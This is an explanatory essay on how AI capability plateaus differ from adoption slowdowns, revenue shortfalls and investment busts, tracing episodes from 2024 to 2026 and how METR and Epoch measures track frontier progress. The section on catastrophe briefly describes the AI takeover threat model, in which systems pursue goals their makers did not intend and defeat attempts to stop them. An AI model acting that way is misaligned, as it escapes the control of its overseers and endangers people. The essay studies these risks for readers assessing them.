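# AI capability plateaus, slow adoption and investment busts: why they differ and what each means for catastrophic risk

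## What is a capability plateau, and what is it not?

An AI capability plateau is a lasting halt, or near halt, in the improvement of the most capable AI systems. For more than a decade, developers have improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power, or "compute". In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) found that the compute behind the leading models had more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Capabilities may or may not keep rising as compute grows. Hobbs and colleagues judged that both a plateau near the 2025 level and systems that broadly surpass humans were plausible by 2030, and they declined to assign a probability to either.

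People often confuse a capability plateau with three commercial events. In an adoption slowdown, people and firms take up AI more slowly than before, or than forecasters expected. In a revenue shortfall, AI sales are too small to repay what companies spent to earn them. In an investment bust, AI companies lose much of their market value or funding. Any of these can happen while the best systems keep improving. For instance, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that technology shares fell steeply in November 2026, around the time that OpenAI and Google released new models.

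### Four events and a test for each

Frontier capability means what the most capable AI systems in existence can do, whether or not anyone can buy them. Developers use their own models internally (internal deployment), often before releasing them and sometimes without ever releasing them, so a year of dull product launches is weak evidence about the frontier. *A capability plateau is a long period in which developers keep trying to advance the frontier, but the best system at the end can do little that the best system at the start could not.* Two measures of frontier capability are the time horizon, tracked by the research organisation METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score.

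A near halt can still include some progress. In the "Progress Stalls" scenario from Hobbs and colleagues, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Time horizons still double once, so AI can finish coding tasks of about four hours and web-browsing tasks of about four minutes, each with a success rate above 50%. In "Progress Slows", time horizons keep doubling, but each doubling takes 30% longer than before. By 2030, AI can finish two-day coding tasks and one-hour web-browsing tasks. A slowdown and a plateau lead to quite different capabilities within five years, so evidence of slower growth is not enough to show a plateau.

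Limits on one source of progress are not a plateau either. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relays two claims from a Stanford study of AI: that scaling is hitting limits, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Developers can raise capability in ways other than scaling, such as improving algorithms and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The second claim is about revenue, and either claim could be true without the other.

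*An adoption slowdown has happened if the use of AI by people and organisations grows more slowly than it did before, or more slowly than forecasters expected.* Economists call the spread of a technology's use through an economy diffusion. Growth in use can fall short of forecasts without slowing down. In the late 1990s, investors paid for fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko recalls in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that it was doubling each year. That was still fast growth, but several cable companies went bankrupt.

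*A revenue shortfall occurs when AI sales, over the working life of the equipment behind them, do not cover the cost of buying and running it.* Most of that cost is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Sales can grow quickly and still fall short. Transformer cites the investor Harris Kupperman, who estimated in 2025 that the industry would need sales of $160 billion a year for at least a decade, more than ten times its sales at the time, to break even on that year's capital expenditure. He later raised the figure to $320 billion or more because he had come to expect data centres to go out of date faster, although what customers were paying had not changed.

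*An investment bust is a sharp drop in the value of AI companies, or in the money that investors and lenders will give them.* A bust is weak evidence about whether a technology works. Odlyzko considers the British railway mania of the 1840s the largest technology bubble in history relative to the size of the economy. Its investors did terribly, yet almost all the lines stayed in use, and Britain kept a rail network far ahead of any other country's. The Financial Times columnist Katie Martin, in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, makes the same point about the internet, which "worked out pretty well" but still crashed the markets.

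Capability can also plateau while adoption grows. Hobbs and colleagues compare a plateau with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then stuck at about 500 knots because drag increases so steeply near the speed of sound. Airlines went on to carry far more people at that speed. They think a technical stall in AI could likewise coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also treats capability and adoption separately, sorting its scenarios by the pace of capability and listing the breadth of adoption as another uncertainty.

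### The loop that joins them

People confuse these events partly because each one affects a different stage of the same cycle. Investment pays for compute. Compute and research raise capability, which makes new products possible. People using those products bring in revenue, and that revenue, together with the expectation of more, attracts more investment.

Economists have modeled this circle. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), AI capabilities raise output, and output finances compute for experiments, training and running finished models, which raises capabilities further. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue, so the circle can operate within one company. *GATE* (2025) models the same kind of circle across the whole economy. Investment pays for effective compute, which automates work, and the extra output encourages more investment.

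Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly two- to sixfold. Together they multiply effective compute by about 10 to 30 each year. If funding ran out and training compute stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency could in principle keep improving at the same rate. That rate might also fall, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute.

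Each link has its own delay. The delay between money and compute is longer for larger sums. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates almost no wait for renting chips, about half a year for buying tens of thousands of them, one to two years for building a data centre and four to five for a new chip factory. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, though GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) uses the same institute's data and reports a wider range of just over one year to about 3.6. Part of the spread may come from which milestone counts as the end of construction, since Epoch AI records a site's first power and its first gigawatt separately.

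Turning compute into capability takes a training run of weeks to months, plus time for the experiments before it. A developer can add a new model to a chat service it already sells almost immediately, but wide use takes far longer. Electricity took decades to go from invention to widespread adoption, as the journalist Kelsey Piper noted in a 2024 newsletter on the possibility of an AI bust. Revenue follows use quickly when customers pay by the month, but does not follow when the product is free. Epoch AI expects investors to respond to sales in stages, funding one tranche and watching what it earns before deciding again. Expectations can change without waiting for sales, so share prices can move in a day and against the sales figures. The Nasdaq index lost over 5% on 20 November 2026, three days after the chipmaker Nvidia beat forecasts, according to Hindustan Times' *How much more air can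 come out of the AI trade?*.

These delays are one reason a break at one link need not reach the next. Data centres that companies have already paid for can still open after new investment stops. Epoch AI estimates that even if total investment in compute slowed, laboratories could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by taking it from other uses. A developer can also bypass part of the loop by using its own models for AI research, which can raise capability without any sales, though it still has to pay for the compute.

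However, a break in one trend can spread to the others if it lasts longer than the delays between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which investments fail to earn revenue and companies sharply cut their spending on scaling, which could cap capability. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) describes a shorter loop that need not involve capability, in which falling share prices make it harder to raise money, companies postpone data centres, their suppliers lose orders, and the lost revenue cuts investment again.

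| Event | What changes | Who measures it | How fast it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | What the best systems can do | METR, Epoch AI, government testers; developers, for unreleased models | Each new model adds a reading; a lasting halt takes a year or more to show |
| Adoption slowdown | How many people and organisations use AI, and how much | Statistical offices, survey firms, developers' own counts | Years |
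| Revenue shortfall | AI sales against the cost of earning them | Company accounts, financial analysts | Quarters for sales; years to know whether the equipment paid for itself |
| Investment bust | Share prices, new funding, planned capital expenditure | Stock exchanges, lenders, company reports | Days for share prices; months for spending plans; a year or more for data centres |

### Why the plateau has a special place in arguments about catastrophe

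Racing is one of three dangers that often come up in writing on catastrophic risk from AI. Developers or states race when they cut safety effort to keep up with rivals. Racing does no harm by itself, but it makes the other two dangers more likely, and a developer that slows down alone may only fall behind.

Misuse means using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example through cyber attacks or biological weapons. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, make misuse harder to prevent because anyone can run them and nobody can recall them.

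AI takeover means AI systems gaining power that humans cannot take back. The usual fear is that systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and be capable enough to defeat attempts to stop them.

The worst versions of these dangers mostly require systems more capable than today's. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, reduces the case for existential risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of the paper's "survival stories", one of these premises is false. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, so the first premise is false regardless of the goals of AI systems or the quality of human oversight.

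*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the same thought into probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy; *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over; and *p*₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare. One path to disaster runs through a takeover by AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare but which brings ruin anyway, with probability *p*₄. The chance of that path is

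*p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

Every path of this kind begins with the arrival of transformative AI, so halving *p*₁ halves the total if nothing else changes, and a *p*₁ of zero makes the total zero. Weak sales or a stock-market crash can lower *p*₁ only indirectly, by cutting the loop's funding for long enough, and they don't change the models that already exist. Piper accordingly advised policymakers to separate the question of whether investors' bets will pay off from the question of where society is headed.

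The argument works only if the plateau lasts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have a few thousand years in mind, whereas the OECD scenario runs to 2030. If progress halts for five years and a new method then restarts it, the risk falls only to the extent that people use the time well. Past progress has been uneven. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that apparent stagnation has often ended in rapid advances.

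### Chosen pauses, and the level at which progress stops

A plateau happens to developers who are still trying to advance. In a pause, they stop trying, either by choice or because a government makes them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call a worldwide ban on more powerful AI a "cultural plateau", and Hobbs and colleagues also include policy as a possible cause of their stall, because they classify futures by outcome. The cause matters for risk because a pause leaves know-how and hardware in place, so capability can jump when the pause ends or when one developer resumes work early.

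The two may also become hard to tell apart from outside. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that by early December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had published a second essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development, and OpenAI had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a metric for doing so. If such efforts succeed, growth will slow on every chart, and the charts alone will not show that developers chose to slow down.

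The capability level at which AI plateaus matters as much as how long the plateau lasts. A plateau is below the dangerous level for a particular harm if even the best systems cannot cause that harm, and above it if some already can. This level differs between harms, so AI could plateau when it is unable to seize power from humans but able to help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that systems of roughly human-level intelligence could threaten humanity without being superintelligent, so a plateau at about human level might not prevent a takeover.

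For cyber attacks, AI may already have crossed the line. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* accepts that a stall might prevent the most severe projected risks, but argues for preparing anyway, partly because current systems already strain existing defences when developers combine them with tools and software for acting on their own. The paper dates from February 2026, and the most advanced systems have improved since. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI can do some university-level mathematics. By November, Zvi was reporting that Anthropic's Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A plateau that began now would start from that higher level, and AI's existing abilities would keep spreading to more people.

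## How have plateaus, slow adoption and investment busts been confused?

Since 2024, commentators have announced the end of the AI boom several times, citing different news each time. When a new model disappoints, a survey finds that companies earn little from AI, or share prices drop, people take that event as proof of the others. They do this in four main ways.

Some people make the *symptom inference*, treating one of these events as a sign of another. They reason that if AI loses money, the models must have stopped improving. When Nvidia's share price fell sharply in early 2025, Freddie de Boer cited the fall in *Is AI the Greatest Invention or Overhyped?* to support his view that talk about AI was "hype-ridden", although investors had sold because a Chinese start-up had cheaply built a comparable model.

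The *causal inference* is that one event brings about another, usually that progress stops when the money runs out. ArnoldIT's *AI Balloon* (2024) quotes a Windows Central headline from August 2024, in which a burst bubble might send the technology "to an Early Deathbed Before Its Prime". The claim has a mechanism, since investment pays for compute, but the headline doesn't specify how long the loss of funding would have to last.

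People who confuse the three usually use "bubble", "hype" or "wall" to cover them all. *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, an August 2024 paper, joins two of these words in its title. Hype is exaggeration about what AI can do, and a bubble is a price that investors should not have paid. Anyone who treats them as the same thing will take a fall in prices as evidence about AI's abilities. The paper's abstract still warns that the harmful effects will outlast the bubble.

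Finally, some people take one of these events as an *all-clear*, concluding that the danger has passed. In October 2025, the Internet Governance Project's *The Coming AI Bust* argued that over-investment in data centres, chips and power confirmed that AI is "just distributed computing", and that Washington should worry less about national security and more about economic competitiveness. The spending does show what AI systems run on, but we can infer little from that about what they can do.

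### The "AI bust" debate, summer 2024

Technology shares temporarily lost $800 billion in value on one Monday in the summer of 2024. Platformer's *Three reasons we're in an AI bubble (and four reasons we're not)* traced investors' doubts to capital expenditure far above AI profits and to innovation that seemed to be slowing. The word "bubble" therefore covered a fall in share prices, a revenue shortfall and a possible slowdown in capability.

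Others thought the bust had already begun. *When will the AI bubble burst?* (Carrigan, 2024) quotes a New Statesman article suggesting that people might one day remember 24 July 2024 as they remember 10 March 2000, when the dot-com crash started. A week into that crash, the New York Times reported that the Nasdaq had bounced back, yet by October 2002 technology shares had lost almost 80% of their peak value. The article is right that a bust is hard to recognise while it is happening, but it doesn't help readers judge whether the technology is still improving.

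In September, the technology writer Ed Zitron argued in *The Subprime AI Crisis* (Where's Your Ed At) that OpenAI, on course to lose $5 billion that year, had to raise at least $3 billion, and probably closer to $10 billion, "to survive". The losses were real, but OpenAI's failure would not stop its rivals, who could hire its staff and rent its computers.

Kelsey Piper had replied to the sceptics in Vox's newsletter in August. She had heard complaints that model releases were late, commercial applications were slow to appear, free open models were undercutting paid ones and AI cost a great deal. Only the late releases are evidence about capability, and they are weak evidence. Piper thought many critics had unrealistic ideas about how fast a new technology should make money. However, she took seriously the possibility that the next round of very expensive models would fail at the hard problems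 that would justify billion-dollar training runs. Many start-ups would then close and many investors would lose money, while developers went on making their models cheaper and more reliable. That would be an investment bust with slower progress in capability, but not a plateau.

She was more worried about the all-clear. In her view, much of the public understood "AI safety" as the claim that superintelligent systems would arrive within a few years. If they didn't, she expected to hear a lot of "it turns out we didn't need AI safety." Her own case for safety runs as follows:

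1. There is no reason to think that AI able to reason as well as humans, and much faster, is impossible.
2. Such systems would be enormously valuable, so people will keep trying to build them.
3. Releasing systems that act independently would be very dangerous, because nobody yet knows how to oversee them properly.

None of these steps depends on a date or a share price. Piper noted that even Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of generative AI, usually tells her that superintelligence is possible but will need a new approach. She wrote that if one company tries and fails to build a powerful system, the right response is relief at having more time to work out good policy.

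The second step is the one a bust could weaken. People will keep trying as long as someone pays them, but a long enough funding shortage would leave fewer of them trying. Piper relied on thousands of people working on the problem from many angles. That makes a complete halt unlikely, but we can infer little from it about how fast progress would be.

### The scaling wall, November 2024

For years, developers had made their systems better at a wide range of tasks just by making them bigger. In November 2024, the technology outlet The Information reported that AI's improvement had slowed dramatically, and that OpenAI and its competitors were changing strategy. Commentators said that AI had hit a wall.

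"Wall" could mean that one method was yielding less, that the best systems had stopped improving, or that the industry had nothing left to sell. That December, Piper wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that many people took the news "as proof that the AI wave was all hype". They were judging the whole technology by a slowdown in one method. She was reluctant to give the sceptics credit, since many of them, she said, had predicted far more slowdowns than had happened.

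Two weeks after the report, OpenAI announced new models that were better than its old ones. Piper noted that outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from scale, so The Information may well have been right. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, later described how the gains from scale could have shrunk while models kept improving. In his account, after GPT-4 developers kept enlarging their models and the pre-training that teaches them from huge amounts of text, but each increase improved the models less. From around autumn 2024, they turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model on particular kinds of task. Newport considers the resulting gains much narrower than the earlier ones.

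Piper's own conclusion went too far in the other direction. She wrote that an AI-driven transformation of the world "is definitely going to happen", even if nobody ever trains a larger model, because existing systems could already do much valuable work that nobody had yet organised. This is a good argument that adoption could grow during a capability plateau, but a few weeks of conversations with researchers are not enough evidence that the transformation is certain.

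### Three stories at once, August 2025

In August 2025, bad news about capability, adoption and investment arrived within a few weeks.

OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people after years of anticipation. New Scientist ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", quoted in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* acknowledged that GPT-5 performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on several coding benchmarks, and well below a rival, Grok 4, on ARC-AGI-2, a test of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. But GPT-5 also set a record for time horizons, completing half of software tasks that typically take a person two hours and seventeen minutes.

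How big an advance GPT-5 seemed depended on which earlier model it was compared with. OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4 and was rumoured to have considered calling some of them GPT-5. The new model was a small advance on the latest of these. Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called it an incremental step but "very on-trend", and disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. The sceptics had mistaken a product falling short of its publicity for a slowdown in progress.

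The second story came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 15 August, The Verge published his opinion that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Mezha's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees AI bubble forming as industry costs rise* also quotes his next remark, that AI was "the most important thing to happen in a very long time". Much of the coverage reported his claim about prices but left out his claim about the technology.

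Three days later, Sheryl Estrada (2025) reported in *MIT report*, a Fortune article, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from NANDA, a project at MIT's Media Lab, and was badly misleading because, as Rob Wiblin (2026) found, it included companies that had never run a pilot. Technology shares fell on 19 and 20 August. Beatrice Nolan (2025) reported in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* that Nvidia lost 3.5% and Palantir nearly 10%, and that the Nasdaq was down by more than 1.2% the next morning.

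Investors appear to have made the symptom inference. Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, pointed out that the MIT researchers mostly blamed companies, which had not learned to use the tools or to reorganise work around them. Executives were more inclined to blame the models. Investors, Kahn wrote, read the report "as an indictment of AI as a whole". He added that earlier surveys with similar results had not moved share prices, including one from 2023 in which the consultancy Capgemini found that 88% of pilots never reached production. That suggests investors were already nervous and looking for a reason to sell. In the same newsletter, Kahn reported that OpenAI's monthly revenue had reached $1 billion for the first time, less than a year after Zitron's warning about its survival.

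Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025) combined headlines about a share sell-off, weak profits and a "mass delusion event" into one story, and suggested that the tide might be turning on AI. This was a fair description of the public mood, but only the story about profits included a measurement. The day before, Alberto Romero's *They Are Sacrificing the Economy on the Altar of a Machine God* (2025) had described how people correctly define a bubble as prices far above real value, then assume that there was never anything of value inside it.

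In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had botched the launch so badly that Washington might wrongly conclude that AI progress had stopped, and make poor decisions as a result. Obsolete recalls that in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, concern had risen largely because people had realised that AI was further along than they thought. Concern can also fall when people think progress has stopped, even if they are wrong.

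### Plateau, crash and apocalypse, December 2025 to 2026

By December, the confusion had reached Chatham House, a leading foreign-policy institute. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) traced talk of a bubble to "the faltering promise of constant improvement and an unclear route to profitability", though it treated these as separate pressures. As evidence on profits, it noted that hundreds of millions of people enjoyed chatbots such as ChatGPT, but far fewer reportedly paid for an advanced version. It also made the sensible point that if models stopped improving, investors would lose one of their main reasons for paying so much.

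The weak point was Chatham House's claim, stated as fact, that large language models "are hitting a performance plateau". Its evidence was that each gain required increasingly expensive training. But rising costs do not amount to a plateau as long as developers can pay them or find cheaper methods. The claim looked outdated within months, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* "smashed records on software development benchmarks". By then coding agents were also earning their makers large sums, which made the route to profit somewhat clearer.

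Chatham House still saw risks in a bust, which it thought might push American developers towards military contracts and allow China to gain from their retreat.

In January 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent voice on its dangers, told the Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". He said this could cause a real financial crash, because many of the people investing trillions expected AI to keep advancing at its current pace. Dan Milmo's *'We could hit a wall'* also reports that Bengio considered a stall "a minority scenario" and continued progress more likely. Bengio linked the two carefully, explaining how a stall could cause a crash and indicating how likely he thought a stall was. Later that month at Davos, he again discussed market bubbles separately from the science, and said that even today's AI could transform economies, according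 to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026).

Readers may mistakenly reverse his argument and take the next crash as proof that AI progress has hit a wall. A stall could cause a crash, but so could other things. David Bader, a data scientist in the same Guardian article, worried about what would happen to the debt behind the data centres if human-level AI failed to appear "on expected timelines". That could happen if progress were merely slower than lenders hoped. No wall appeared over the next few months, when Claude Mythos set the records that Second Thoughts describes.

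Matthew Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, published in 2026 on the blog of the Law and Political Economy Project, is the most direct argument for worrying about an AI bubble instead of a catastrophe. Scherer argued that fears of mass unemployment and extinction distract policymakers from an approaching financial crisis. He wrote that language models predict plausible text without regard for truth, so their errors are permanent, and that linking models into "agents" multiplies those errors. He also wrote that most companies had seen no return on their AI investments, that AI had produced no measurable productivity gains across the economy, and that a 2025 study had found AI made programmers 19% slower. He concluded that fears of extinction were "speculative".

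This argument infers from low returns that the technology is limited, and then that the danger is low. But low returns in 2025 are evidence about how companies used the AI of 2025, and the danger that worries people such as Bengio comes mainly from later systems. His claim that the technology can never be reliable would be a better reason for calm if it were right, because an unreliable machine would struggle to overpower anyone. That claim is hard to reconcile with the progress of coding agents, which by 2026 were setting records on software benchmarks and earning their makers large sums.

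Scherer's argument about the bubble was stronger. Eight technology companies made up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, and technology firms expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, increasingly with borrowed money. Because many of the loans behind data centres would fall due within a few years, he conceded that a crash could come "even if AI turns out to be transformative in the long run". This undercuts his title. If AI can transform the world and still ruin its investors, a bubble does not rule out a catastrophe, and policymakers may have to prepare for both.

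Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* played down extreme risks more mildly. It welcomed policymakers' shift away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, because time and money were limited and other harms were more pressing. But it added that protective measures would become necessary as systems approached human-level intelligence. Share prices and sales figures could not overturn this view, because it is a judgement about priorities.

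### The mirror error

Optimists make the reverse mistake when they treat rising valuations or capital expenditure as proof that powerful AI is near. In late 2024, Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* conceded that technology investors sometimes get an entire sector wrong, as they did with clean technology in the 2000s. But it judged them usually right, and it took the industry's plan to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the next year as "a signal that they have already seen something real". This argument has some merit, because developers see their own models before the public does, and a company that spends heavily has presumably looked at them first. Even so, Platformer found existing uses of AI more persuasive than the spending.

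"Something real" also falls a long way short of human-level AI. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in October 2025 that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments that companies were proposing for the coming decade. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of work. Cahn was describing what the investments would need to pay off, not predicting that AGI would arrive. The planned spending doesn't show that AGI is coming either, because the companies may have other reasons to invest. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told the Guardian that AI could change advertising, search and software enough to be a huge opportunity without AGI, and that the sums were not outrageous compared with the $600 billion a year that goes into oil and gas extraction.

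Nolan reports that the investor Ray Dalio was sure AI would change the world, but thought some people were "confusing that with the investments being successful". People can also make the reverse mistake, becoming overconfident about the technology because they are optimistic about the shares.

Both camps can use the same figure as evidence. Platformer's reasoning would make the $650 billion planned for 2026 a stronger signal than the quarter-trillion that impressed it in 2024, while Scherer cites the same $650 billion as a measure of the bubble. The figure cannot settle the argument, because companies would spend that much whether they had seen something extraordinary or had only convinced one another that it was coming.

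## How would we know that frontier capability had stalled?

Spending and share prices are only indirect evidence of whether AI has stopped improving, so we have to look at tests of the systems themselves. Two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, go back far enough to show a trend. Both can make steady progress look like a halt, so it helps to know how they work before interpreting a flat line.

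### How the two yardsticks work

Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed METR's time horizon measure because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant for real work. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes.

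That figure comes from a fitted curve. METR has a suite of about 230 tasks, and each model usually attempts each task eight times. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds and *t* is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate, and for 80% it is

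*h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, but only a sixteenth if β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of job they can be trusted with.

Epoch AI's index applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and a model's expected score rises along an S-curve as its capability increases relative to that difficulty. Because Epoch estimates everything together, it can compare two models that took different tests, provided that other models took both. The units are arbitrary, but the writer Ramez Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

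Both organisations re-estimate old scores when they change their tests, so scores are comparable only within one edition. Epoch's changes are usually small. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. METR's can be large. When it moved to a bigger task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. In March, METR also fixed a statistical mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

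### The readings in late 2026

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | METR edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | After the March 2026 fix |

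By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's original task suite to measure well, so METR began building harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the results for public models. Some of the new tasks would take humans far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR found some capabilities were still improving exponentially. On the earlier plot, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months.

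The results were much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks bear on whether AI could take over AI research, where choosing a good question matters as much as writing code.

Epoch's index shows no halt either. In the September 2026 edition the top score was 167, for GPT-6 Astra, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. By Naam's rule of thumb, a 17-point gain would mean a roughly tenfold longer horizon at 80% success. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived in November and matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

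A third measure comes from inside a developer. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, in which case the frontier as a whole sped up by less. Even allowing for these doubts, the index does not come close to showing a plateau.

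### What can look like a plateau

The best-documented false alarm followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, the top score stayed near 126, and many people felt that AI had stopped getting better. In the eighteen months after March 2024, the top score rose by more than 20 points, which by Naam's rule is at least four doublings of the 80% time horizon, or a sixteenfold increase.

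The flat year was a gap between releases. One developer had made an unusually large advance, and other developers needed a year to surpass it. The top score on any such chart rises in steps, at irregular intervals. Claude Opus 4.6 came only two months after the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and its estimated horizon was twice as long, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

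Public impressions can lag behind rising test scores. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* described a widespread feeling in late 2024 that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4. Yet between June 2023 and September 2024, the top AI score on the hardest set of a test of PhD-level science questions rose from barely above chance to above that of human experts. Few people noticed this progress because few ask chatbots such questions.

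Benchmark scores can also stop rising because models are close to the maximum. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, listed the gains that leading models had made by October 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the set that TIME described, the best score rose from about 75% to 85% in under a year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it rose from about 5% to 25%. The GPQA gain was smaller in percentage points, but it removed two-fifths of the remaining errors, and some of the rest may have come from faulty questions that no model could get right. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, a score of 25% left plenty of room for improvement. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98% on its hardest tier and Epoch had declared that tier saturated, so scores on it will stay flat whether or not AI keeps improving.

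METR's old suite had the same trouble, though less obviously. It contained no task longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR therefore had few failures from which to set an upper limit, and the estimate came to depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though that record is strictly better than the real one. Without a few strange failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply. Near the edge of a suite, a newer and better model can therefore have a shorter estimated horizon than the one before it. In a separate check, METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, and the estimate fell to about seven hours.

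A single measure can also stay flat for years because it tracks only one ingredient of capability. In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, the models before post-training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that it barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's best model rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Nearly all the progress had come from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. Perplexity has improved sharply again since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. If he is right, that is another reason not to rely on a single measure.

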